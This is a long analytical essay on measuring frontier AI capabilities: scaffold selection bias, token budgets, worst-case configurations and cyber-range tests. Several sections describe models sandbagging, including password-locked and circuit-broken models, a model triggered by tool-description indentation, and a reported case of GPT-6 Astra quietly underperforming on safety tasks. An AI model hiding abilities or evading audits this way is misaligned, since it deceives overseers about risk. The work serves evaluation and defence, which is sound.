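A search can also overstate what a model can do. Suppose ten configurations each have a true success rate of 30%, and the evaluator tests each on a separate set of 50 tasks. The scores will scatter around 30% with a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The best of ten such scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the evaluator can expect the highest score to be about 40%. With 100 such configurations, chance alone would raise the expected highest score to about 46%.

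If the evaluator reports 40%, the tasks that the model solved still show what it can do. But 40% is the wrong forecast, because the winning configuration will average 30% on 50 fresh tasks, like the other nine. An evaluator who has declared it the best scaffold will also have chosen it for no good reason, and may use it for the next model.

The remedy is to choose the best-scoring configuration on one set of tasks and report its score on another. The institute can do this because it separates tuning tasks from test tasks. This is harder when the test is a single large network like Zero Energy, which can't be split in half. Running the chosen configuration again on the same network reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, but doesn't show whether it would do as well on a different network.

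The error from selection doesn't cancel the one from too few attempts. Selection inflates the estimated success rate when the model already succeeds fairly often, while too few attempts are most likely to miss an ability when successes are rare. A large search on a few tasks can therefore produce an inflated average and still leave several tasks wrongly marked as impossible.

### Attackers and the model itself

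How good a search has to be depends on its purpose. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes two purposes. *Human-bounding* elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could do with a model by prompting it, building scaffolds or fine-tuning it. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model might do itself, if something in real use triggers dangerous behaviour that never appeared in the test. Either way, the evaluator tests a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the model in real use.

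When the concern is human attackers, evaluators use a red team to stand in for them and compare the two groups' labour and skill. In Redwood's example, the red team is 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists who might misuse the model. The team has less labour and skill than the whole open-source AI community, but when that community publishes a better scaffold, the team can read about it as easily as a terrorist can.

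This argument seems good for the attackers it covers, but it would be a poor one for a state intelligence agency, which may have more people, more computing power and unpublished methods. The number of people an attacker has may also matter less than it did, since AI agents can now write and test scaffolds. Evaluators who claim that a model cannot do something should therefore state which users their search was meant to match.

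Comparing effort doesn't help when the concern is that the model itself may deliberately underperform, because it could do so even when the most skilled team tests it. Redwood Research gives two ways to argue that the test has still found the limit of the model's ability.

The one that takes less work is to prompt a helpful-only model. The developer lists the reasons a model might underperform: it might be averse to causing harm, imitate a human who would do the task badly, or hold back deliberately to look safe. Training a model to be helpful on a wide range of requests, some of them dangerous, should remove a general aversion to harm, because the aversion will show up during training. It may not remove deliberate underperformance on a handful of important tasks. The developer has to argue separately that such underperformance is unlikely, for example because the model can't think of the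 strategy, or because its scores follow the usual trend from smaller models to larger ones.

The other way is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task itself. This works if a model that would hold back in the test also holds back during the training, and if the training then removes the habit. Redwood gives an example in which the first condition fails. A developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the other five. The model holds back only on one of the test tasks, which is colluding with another AI. Because it never holds back during training, the training doesn't correct the behavior, and the developer wrongly concludes that the model can't collude.

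The second condition can fail if the people who write demonstrations or grade answers don't know what good performance looks like. AI agents on RE-Bench checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like humans might make them worse. Reinforcement learning rewards good answers instead of supplying them, so a model could keep its best strategies from being rewarded by never trying them.

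Redwood judged that the models of its time couldn't underperform in such a targeted way, so prompting a helpful-only model was enough. It is harder to assume that models lack this ability now that GPT-6 Astra has quietly underperformed on OpenAI's safety research tasks.

### Models built to hide an ability

Researchers can't easily study hidden abilities in ordinary models because they don't know what is hidden. Instead, they have trained models to fail unless the prompt contains a password. Researchers can use the password to see the full ability, then check how much of it each elicitation method recovers without the password.

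*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often sufficient to recover the hidden capabilities, even when the demonstrations covered a narrow range of topics. When evaluators could judge answers but not write demonstrations, reinforcement learning often worked too, though less reliably.

*The Elicitation Game*, from early 2025, added a kind of model that hides the ability more thoroughly through circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of a topic. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability in both kinds of model, but activation steering, which alters the signals inside a model as it runs, did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken model. Combining methods seemed to help. The paper recommends fine-tuning whenever the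 evaluator has enough access to do it.

*Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) applies several methods to both kinds of model from *The Elicitation Game*. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly in these newer runs. "Base" and "instruct" are versions of a Mistral model before and after training to follow instructions.

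| Method | Password-locked, base | Password-locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57 | 50 | 61 | 25 |
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58 | 51 | 27 | 28 |
| Adding random noise to the weights | 16 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39 | 21 | 55 | 34 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28 | 18 | 58 | 29 |
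| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52 | 52 | 57 | 39 |

The last row is the paper's own method, which trains small adjustments to only some of the model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. It selects the heads whose connections to related heads weaken most when the model underperforms.

No method scores highest in every column. An evaluator who gave the circuit-broken base model only five worked examples would report 27%, but starting the model's answer for it gets 61%. Ordinary fine-tuning, which *The Elicitation Game* recommends, did worse than either kind of prompting on the password-locked models. It was also erratic. Fine-tuning all the weights of the password-locked base model averaged 28% over five runs, with a spread of 17 points.

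The results also depend on the model. In another experiment, Niyigaba and colleagues instructed models to underperform on a general-knowledge test. Five worked examples raised Qwen3-32B's score from 27% to 73% but lowered Mistral-24B's from 24% to 16%. Full fine-tuning brought Mistral-24B's score to 68%. A method that worked on an earlier model is therefore sensible to try first, but its failure on a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks the capability.

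### When the evaluator doesn't know what is hidden

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the problem more realistic by turning it into a contest. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) on some tests. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages in mid-thought, to attract suspicion. A blue team had 160 person-hours to find the two that sandbagged.

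In this phase the blue team read transcripts, tried prompts and used probes that look for signs of deception in a model's internal signals. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and would have released only one model, which was one of the two underperformers. That model had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers, so its mistakes looked genuine.

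The blue team then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. It still judged only two of the five correctly, partly because it ran out of time. However, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored the full performance of both underperforming models. It sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to know what the model can do, especially if attackers could fine-tune it as well.

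The demonstration had to come from the right task. Training on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, did not reliably restore the ability. This is less encouraging than the 2024 result with demonstrations on a narrow range of topics, probably because one of the two models underperformed so selectively. It failed only on hacking tasks, and only when its tool descriptions had the usual four-space indentation. Its ability returned when the indentation was two spaces. Few evaluators would think to vary the indentation or to report it as part of the configuration.

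Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers fine-tune on the test task for now, to remove any underperformance without having to detect it. Their results may not fully carry over to other settings. The red team built the underperformance in, and underperformance that arose on its own might be harder to remove. Both underperforming models came from the same Llama model, and all the tests had clear right answers. The demonstrations also came from a stronger model. For the strongest model in existence, people would have to write the demonstrations, if they can do the task at all.

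Outside evaluators who reach a model only through an API often can't fine-tune it, so they can't use the method that worked best here. Their failed searches are evidence about what people with the same access could do, but much weaker evidence about what someone who steals the weights could do.

### How long does the answer last?

Even a thorough search can only use the methods available at the time, so it may miss abilities that later methods would reveal. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have brought out previously unseen abilities, sometimes long after a model's release. Someone may later build a better scaffold, or cheaper computing may let users afford larger token budgets.

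Redwood Research suggests treating deployment as a series of short periods. The developer tests the model under conditions at least as favourable to an attacker as current ones, and repeats the test as scaffolds and training methods advance. Each result then has to hold only until the next test, perhaps with a safety margin for changes in between. The AI Security Institute adds that elicitation may help with forecasting, since the capabilities that take elaborate work to elicit from today's model may give a rough idea of what later models will do.

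Retesting protects people only if the developer can act on a bad result. A company that serves a model from its own computers can add safeguards, restrict access or withdraw the model. A company that has published the weights can still learn from a retest that its earlier claim was wrong, but it can't change the copies that other people already have.

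## What should be reported when more compute keeps raising the score?

An AI agent rereads the record of its work at every step, and both what it reads and what it writes count toward its token budget. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) A long run can therefore use tens of millions of tokens even though the agent writes only a small share of them.

Most evaluators stop a run when it reaches a cap on tokens, steps, time or money. They score an unfinished task as a failure, whether the agent was hopelessly lost or just needed ten more minutes. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a simulated network called The Last Ones for hacking tests, which would take a human expert about 20 hours to complete. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with a cap of 10 million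 would have recorded only failures, even for models that could complete it with a larger budget.

An evaluator can use a given amount of compute in two ways. *Serial* compute goes into one long attempt, which gives the agent time to explore and recover from mistakes. *Parallel* compute is split across several shorter attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. An evaluator could run one attempt of 50 million tokens or ten of 5 million, and only the long attempt would have had a chance of completing The Last Ones.

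### The capability curve

If the model and the rest of the configuration stay fixed, the score S is a function of the compute budget x, and a plot of S(x) is called a *capability curve*. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget tested, the score at that budget is a lower bound on what the model can do with more compute.

Evaluators don't need a separate experiment for each budget. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a paper from AISI, build the curve out of long runs. For each run i, they record the best score sᵢ and the number of tokens κᵢ that the agent had used when it first reached that score. Then

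S(x) = (1/N) Σ sᵢ · 1(κᵢ ≤ x),

where N is the number of runs and 1(κᵢ ≤ x) equals 1 if the agent got there within budget x and 0 otherwise. On a pass-or-fail test, S(x) is simply the share of runs that had succeeded by then.

A curve built this way can't fall, because it credits the agent's best answer even if the agent later replaces it with a worse one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs where the agent got no feedback, success rates dropped on most of their tests. METR raises another problem in a July 2026 note on measuring agents. Someone who expects to work for a day plans differently from someone who expects to work for a week, so the first part of a long run may differ from a run in which the agent knows its budget is small. Nobody seems to know how large this effect is.

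A flat curve doesn't prove that the model has reached its ceiling either. The curve may flatten because the scaffold handles long runs badly or because the evaluator forgot about a time limit.

Low token caps reduce scores most on long tasks. For 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent used to solve the task with the time a skilled human would need. The token count grew roughly as a power of human time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1. As a rule of thumb, AISI says that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions and a week's work takes billions. These figures don't fit the exponent well, since 60 times as much human time should require at most about 60 times as many tokens, not a thousand times as many. The upward trend seems more reliable than the rates, and it means that a fixed cap cuts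 off the longest tasks first.

### What happened when AISI raised the caps

Until late 2025, a modest cap on tokens did little harm, because agents tended to lose track of their work and mostly used extra tokens without making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, reports that this had changed. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private cyber tasks, while Irregular ran its own tasks with up to 1,000 steps. Recent models made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget exceeded 10 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

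McFadyen and colleagues then tested whether the same holds outside hacking. They ran three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks with one simple scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times. In five of these runs, the scaffold showed the agent whether each answer was right, and in the other five it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. Agents could submit up to 999 answers per run. When a run exceeded the agent's context window, the agent replaced the earlier part with a summary.

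The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that evaluators typically use and the cap in this study.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line jobs) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
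| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Compute matters on the software tests even though the gains there were small. Evaluators already use large budgets for these tests, and AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because there were only 12 tasks, so one task is worth more than 8 points, and because the variation in the gain between models was almost as large as the average gain.

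McFadyen and colleagues also include two sets of earlier cyber results, with ten models on 71 short hacking tasks and five on The Last Ones. To decide whether a curve had levelled off, they looked at the last doubling of the budget and calculated

g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2,

which is the gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth "weak" if g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. By this rule, all ten models were still improving on the short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On The Last Ones, the oldest and newest models had both levelled off, but the oldest was stuck near the start and the newest had completed most of the steps. A plateau therefore needs its score beside it.

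### Why extra compute did not help on the health test

On HealthBench, every model's score levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget 625 times as large added almost nothing. AISI's explanation is that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an attack. A model answering a medical question can't check its answer in this way. McFadyen and colleagues add that the scaffold may be poorly suited to the test, or that the AI grader may not detect further improvement.

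The score also depends on how the evaluator spends the compute. When McFadyen and colleagues split the HealthBench budget into ten shorter runs and kept the best answer from each set, the share of tasks with an above-median answer rose from 50% to 78%. The same split raised the success rate on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but it added less than 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. The three newest of the six models did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one, so an evaluator who always splits the budget would understate their capabilities.

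Only someone who can tell which of the ten answers is best benefits from the gain on HealthBench, and most patients, unlike hackers, get no clear sign of success. Telling the agent whether its answers are right may be unrealistic for the same reason. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent submit further answers raised its score by 25 points when it was told whether each one was right, and by 9 points when it wasn't. The larger gain is relevant where users can check answers themselves, as they can with code or a formal proof, but on an open question in medicine, most of it comes from feedback that nobody will have.

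### Budgets and the apparent speed of progress

The budget also affects estimates of how fast AI is improving. A *time horizon* measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, evaluators estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then fit an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time.

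AISI uses a stricter 80% horizon for its cyber tasks. The horizon of the strongest models it tested was roughly 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller cap, that horizons double every 4.7 months. At that rate, raising the cap increased the measured horizon as much as about 13 months of progress would.

Newer models gain more from a larger budget, so the trend is steeper at larger budgets. For models released over the previous year, AISI found a slope about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If horizons double every four months at one budget, a 60% steeper slope at another means they double every two and a half months. McFadyen and colleagues compared models task by task to find the source of the gains. Newer models solved harder tasks and succeeded more consistently on tasks within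 their reach, while reductions in token use were less uniform. However, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test.

This matters for anyone who uses a published trend to plan ahead. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. A trend in METR's 50% horizons on software tasks can't be compared directly with AISI's 4.7 months, because the tasks, success rates and budgets all differ. In its original 2025 work on time horizons, METR gave models enough tokens for their success rates to plateau. That is a sensible rule, but evaluators have to check it again for each model, because a new model may keep improving past the limit where older ones plateaued.

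### When the ranking flips

Suppose an evaluator tests two models with budgets from 1 million to 100 million tokens. Over that range, model A's score rises from 40% to 45% and model B's rises from 35% to 65%. A is ahead at the smallest budget but 20 points behind at the largest. If each model's score rises by a constant amount every time the budget doubles, the curves cross at about 2.5 million tokens, where both models score 41%.

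METR's July note describes several ways to turn a curve into a number. Applied to these models, the simplest give the following results.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at a fixed budget of 1 million tokens | S(1 million) | 40% | 35% |
| Score at a fixed budget of 100 million tokens | S(100 million) | 45% | 65% |
| Score at the plateau | S(x) at the x where growth falls below a set limit | No plateau found | No plateau found |
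| Tokens needed for a score of 40% | Smallest x with S(x) ≥ 40% | 1 million | 2.2 million |
| Tokens needed for a score of 50% | Smallest x with S(x) ≥ 50% | Not reached | 10 million |
| Gain per tenfold increase in budget | Change in S(x) / change in log₁₀ x | 2.5 points | 15 points |

A score at a fixed compute budget is enough if scores level off early as compute increases. It is less useful when scores keep climbing, and METR cites criticism on this point from Noam Brown, a researcher known for his work on OpenAI's reasoning models. In the example, an evaluator who stops at 1 million tokens would rank the models in the wrong order for anyone with a larger budget.

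Reporting the score at the plateau avoids choosing an arbitrary compute budget, but it is impossible if the curve never levels off. Evaluators can then be tempted to declare a plateau when their money runs out.

The spending needed to reach a fixed score helps track how quickly an ability becomes cheap. But it has no finite value if a model never reaches that score, and the ranking of models depends on the score chosen. Model A reaches 40% for less money, while only model B reaches 50%. The score gain per tenfold increase in compute shows that B improves more with extra compute, but it leaves out the starting score, and some curves have no steady slope.

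METR also describes a score that takes account of cost. The evaluator chooses a function U(s, x) for how much a user values score s after spending x, finds the budget that is best for that user, and reports the free score ŝ that would be equally valuable:

U(ŝ, 0) = max U(S(x), x) over all x.

A company choosing a coding assistant could probably write down such a function. This would be much harder for an evaluator worried about terrorists, because the function depends on how much the terrorists value success.

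For these two models, the most informative short report would probably be that A scores at least 45% and B at least 65% at 100 million tokens, that B is still gaining 15 points per tenfold increase in tokens, and that A leads below 2.5 million tokens. A's score is a lower bound too because it is still rising slowly. A different scaffold could change the order again, so the comparison holds only for the scaffold tested.

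### Comparing the agent with a person

Let H(x) be the score a human expert reaches after spending x, and let H⁻¹(s) and S⁻¹(s) be what the human and the agent, respectively, must spend to reach score s. With costs in dollars, METR's human-relative measures can be written as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Human-equivalent spending | H⁻¹(S(x)) for one agent budget x | The evaluator needs the whole human curve, and the result still depends on x |
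| Expenditure horizon | Largest x with S(x) ≥ H(x) | It has no finite value if the agent wins at every budget, and it is unstable if the two curves have similar slopes |
| Largest saving | max of H⁻¹(S(x)) − x | It can become undefined if the agent reaches scores that no human does |
| Relative cost | H⁻¹(s) / S⁻¹(s) for one target score s | It can change a great deal with the target |

Suppose an agent scores 40 on a task after spending $100 and 45 after $1,000, then stops improving. A human scores 40 after $800, 45 after $1,000 and 60 after $2,000. At $100, the agent's human-equivalent spending is $800, a saving of $700, and its relative cost advantage at a score of 40 is eightfold. The expenditure horizon is $1,000. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* summarizes this horizon as the budget below which the AI is the better deal and above which the human is.

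The time horizon is a simpler measure in this family. The evaluator gives the agent a fixed budget, scores each task as a pass or a fail against a human result, and combines the results. This requires less human data than the full curve H(x), but it doesn't record how far apart the agent and the human were.

Human-relative measures are appealing for safety work because a criminal who can't afford an expert may be able to afford an agent. An agent that needs $5,000 of compute for an attack is cheap compared with hiring someone for $50,000. But the measures need reliable human data, which is slow and costly to collect, and they become much less useful once agents outperform people at every budget. METR notes that relative cost is the one measure that still works then, as long as a human can reach the target score.

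### The case for caps

A single run with a large compute budget is often cheap, but the cost adds up over many runs. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest tasks came close to $100 per run. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost about $3,550 for one model in one configuration, and an evaluator may want to test dozens of configurations.

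The returns also diminish. In AISI's example, a model might score 5% at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt. Evaluators have already come close to that number. AISI cites a model that used as many as a billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding existing software, and got further than its predecessors.

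There may be no natural point at which to stop adding compute. METR quotes a 2025 paper by Kapoor and colleagues, which points out that the accuracy of AlphaCode, an early system for writing programs, rose from close to zero to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. An evaluator can't measure the best score possible with unlimited compute, and so can't keep a promise to report it.

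Another argument for caps is that they help a test distinguish between models, which it can't do if most models solve nearly every task. AISI kept a cap of 2.5 million tokens on its cyber tasks partly because without it, "success rates are so high that time horizons become impossible to calculate".

The argument is reasonable for comparing models, but it is a poor reason to use the capped score as an estimate of danger. A cap that stops strong models from solving the tasks hides the ability the evaluator is looking for. If an uncapped model solves every task, its horizon is longer than the test can measure, and the evaluator needs harder tasks. The evaluator can still publish the capped scores for comparison, because a curve from long runs includes them.

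Results at small budgets also show what someone with little money could do. McFadyen and colleagues give this as a reason to report the low end of the curve along with the high end. Reporting the cost in dollars helps too, because tokens get cheaper over time.

### Saving money without a tight cap

Evaluators can save money by ending runs early when continuing is unlikely to raise the score. McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run once the agent learned that it had the right answer, or when an AI judge found that it had submitted essentially the same answer three times in a row. This *adaptive stopping* worked well on some tests. At least 92% of runs without feedback on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because of repeated answers, long before the budget ran out. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs without feedback used the whole budget. The judge may stop an agent that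 was about to change its approach, and it may be stricter on some tests than on others.

Irregular proposes another guide, the *cost per success*, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Consider 100 runs at a hard task:

| Cap per run | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $200 | 4 | $50 |
| $10 | $850 | 30 | $28 |
| $50 | $3,500 | 36 | $97 |

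With a very low cap almost nothing succeeds, and with a very high one most of the money goes to runs that went wrong early. In these invented figures, $10 is the best value of the three caps. AISI and Irregular found the same fall and rise in cost per success on real tasks, and AISI suggests using the lowest point to choose a budget. That budget is a good estimate of what a thrifty attacker would spend, but it is too low for finding out what the model can do. Six more runs succeed at $50 than at $10, and some of those may be on tasks the model never solves for less.

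Evaluators could use smaller runs to forecast scores at the largest token budgets. If the score rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget, an evaluator can measure it up to 10 million tokens and extend the line to 100 million. AISI is developing methods for this but still lists it as an open question. A straight line would have overestimated the scores of many older models, which improved at first and then stopped. It also can't predict the first success on a task that no model completes below 30 million tokens, because every smaller run scores zero. Measuring partial progress gives forecasters usable data from smaller runs. The Last Ones does this by counting how many of 32 steps the agent has completed. Until such forecasts have a track record, reports should visibly separate the predicted part of a curve from the measured part.

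AISI is also trying to define *minimum informative budgets* by checking when extra compute stops adding to the set of tasks a model can solve. McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solvable if the model solves it in at least two independent runs, which reduces the chance of being misled by a lucky success. Beyond that budget, the average score may keep rising as the model solves the same tasks more reliably. For a claim that a model can't do something, which tasks it can solve matters more than how reliably it solves them.

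Such a minimum would help evaluators avoid both wasteful runs and failures that only reflect too little compute. But it would apply only to a particular model and kind of task, and newer models are the most likely to need more. To find it, evaluators would sometimes have to run well past it, because they can only tell that the score has stopped rising by adding compute and seeing no improvement.

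## When should the most dangerous configuration be reported?

An attacker who can pay for more tokens can usually also write their own system prompt, build a better scaffold and try to get past the safeguards. To learn what such a person could do, an evaluator needs the worst-case configuration, the most dangerous one within a declared set. It is hard to decide what belongs in the set and, as several incidents in 2026 showed, hard to run those configurations without endangering anyone.

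### Choosing the set

Let R(m, c) measure the risk from model m in configuration c, with higher numbers meaning more danger. R could be the success rate on a hacking test, or the share of harmful requests that the model answers. For a declared set A, the worst case is

W(m, A) = max R(m, c) over every c in A.

Suppose the evaluator adds configurations to A to form a larger set B. The configuration that gave the maximum over A is still in B, so the worst case over B, W(m, B), is at least as high as W(m, A).

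An evaluator who wanted an alarming number could therefore keep adding configurations until one produced it, and a developer who wanted a reassuring number could leave out the configurations with worrying results. The formula doesn't limit which configurations to include, so the limit has to come from the threat model, in particular from what each kind of person controls.

| Person | What they control | What they can't change |
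|---|---|---|
| User of a consumer app | Their requests and the number of attempts | The company's system prompt, the safeguards and the weights |
| Developer using the API | Also the system prompt, tools, scaffold and token budget | The safeguards and the weights |
| Vetted user with wider access | The same, with fewer refusals | The company's monitoring and the weights |
| Customer of a fine-tuning service | The same as an API developer, plus extra training that the company allows | The company's filters and monitoring |
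| Anyone who holds the weights | Everything | Nothing, though they may lack money or skill |

OpenAI's vetted cyber defenders, for example, have wider access, and Thesis9 reports that the company still monitors them. The last row covers people who steal a model as well as those who download an open-weight one.

The set A also changes after release. AISI lists developments that may call for a new test, including access to web search, a longer context window, a fine-tuning service, a new agent framework and a newly discovered way around the safeguards. Each of these can enlarge A, so a worst case measured at launch may be too low a year later. A company that hosts its own model can shrink A, for example by blocking a known jailbreak, but once it has published the weights, A can only grow.

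### Models that do what they are told

An unrestricted worst case is nearly useless for measuring propensities. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a sales agent lies to customers, and A contains every possible system prompt. One of those prompts is an order to lie. A model that follows instructions will mostly obey it, so the evaluator learns only that the model follows instructions.

Here are invented results for two models, showing how often each one lies:

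| System prompt | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Answer customers' questions | 0% | 1% |
| Answer customers' questions and meet a tough sales target | 2% | 30% |
| Lie to customers whenever it helps a sale | 97% | 97% |

Over all three prompts, both models have a worst case of 97%. Without the prompt that orders them to lie, the worst cases are 2% and 30%, a difference that matters to any company with sales targets. An evaluator studying propensity should therefore leave out prompts that ask for the bad behaviour and keep those that ordinary customers might write. Some prompts are hard to classify, such as "Do whatever it takes", which doesn't ask for lies but which a person might take as permission to lie.

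The 97% figure matters if the threat model includes a dishonest business, because the evaluator is then testing how well the model resists misuse, and a model would deserve credit for refusing the order. But the figure doesn't show how often the model lies when nobody asks it to.

### The argument for reporting the worst case

The argument for reporting the most dangerous configuration when evaluating dangerous capabilities is that adversaries choose their configuration. Suppose one user in 100,000 removes a model's refusals and uses it to attack a hospital. The average over all users barely changes, but the hospital has to deal with that one configuration. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that occur without an attacker.

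The argument also assumes that adversaries can find something close to the most dangerous configuration. An amateur probably can't do so alone, but may not need to, because one skilled person can publish a scaffold, or a copy of an open-weight model with its refusals removed, for everyone else to use.

Another premise is that the harm is severe enough to justify planning for a rare event. This is plausible for a biological weapon or an attack on a power grid, but much less so for spam, where the total amount matters more than what the most determined spammer could do.

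Finally, nobody can recall released weights, so the developer of an open-weight model has to consider configurations that people will invent over the following years. This argument is weaker for a company that keeps the weights on its own computers, unless someone steals them.

OpenAI tried to estimate such a worst case before it released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes how the company fine-tuned the model to be as capable as it could make it in two dangerous fields, using reinforcement learning on biology tasks with web browsing and on hacking challenges in a coding environment. The fine-tuned models did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models of the time, gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable in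 biology and did not substantially advance the frontier.

### Does the worst case describe anyone?

A critic could object that nobody uses the model this way. AISI says that the configurations in its July 2026 hacking tests are not commercially available. If A contains configurations that no one in the threat model can reach, the critic is right, and the evaluator should remove them from A.

Often, though, someone can get close to the most dangerous configuration. Vetted customers have versions with fewer refusals, and anyone who stole the weights could remove the rest. The worst-case result for a closed model can also give an early warning about open ones. The Decoder reports that AISI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on the network The Last Ones, where open models trailed the leading closed systems by about seven months. If the lag holds, attacks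 that now require stolen weights will soon be possible with a downloaded model. AISI cautions that its findings don't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps in the abilities of closed ones.

Another objection is that the worst case hides differences between models. With safeguards off, GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't, so Astra is more dangerous for someone who can remove the safeguards. With safeguards on, the order may be different. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

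Evaluators should report W for more than one set of configurations, such as those available to the public and those available to someone with the weights. This won't distinguish two models that both score 100% over the same set, so the evaluator would then need a harder task or another measure, such as cost.

### What the attack costs

I think the objection about cost is the most serious of these for anyone using a worst case to forecast harm.

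 The most dangerous configuration may be too expensive for the people in the threat model, or simply a bad bargain. If success is worth V to an attacker and configuration c costs k(c), a rational attacker picks the configuration with the highest value of

V · R(m, c) − k(c).

Suppose a cheap configuration costs $50 and carries out an attack successfully 30% of the time, while an elaborate one costs $1,500 and succeeds 80% of the time. A criminal who would make $2,000 from a successful attack gains $550 on average with the cheap one and $100 with the elaborate one, so they choose the cheap one, but someone who values success at $1 million chooses the elaborate one.

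An evaluator can allow for this by limiting A to configurations that cost no more than a stated amount, then reporting W for several such limits. Raising the limit only adds configurations to A, so the worst case can't fall. Readers can then look up the result for the kind of attacker that worries them.

Computing is seldom too expensive for an attacker. AISI's tests with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. These figures cover only tokens, and getting past the safeguards, stealing the weights or fine-tuning the model well may cost far more.

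### Zero Energy, condition by condition

AISI's test of the Astra models illustrates how much a worst-case result depends on its conditions. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's designers had planned for attacks and reviewers had checked its security design. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, cites the technical report as saying that the models started on a machine connected to the network but had no login details for the company's systems, and that AISI told them only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

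GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. If the runs were independent, even a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in all 12 runs about 5% of the time.

| Condition | Where it belongs | How it affects the result |
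|---|---|---|
| Cyber safeguards off | Configuration | Makes success more likely than with the public version |
| No human help | Configuration | A skilled person steering the agent might do better |
| No internet access | Configuration | Removes a resource that most attackers have |
| No security team | Environment | Nobody could notice the attack and respond |
| Extra starting access from a setup error | Environment | Let the models skip part of the break-in |
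| Some Windows protections off, and no patches from September 2026 or later | Environment | Probably made the network easier to attack |
| Small network with no cloud systems or real users | Environment | Fewer ways in, but less to search through |

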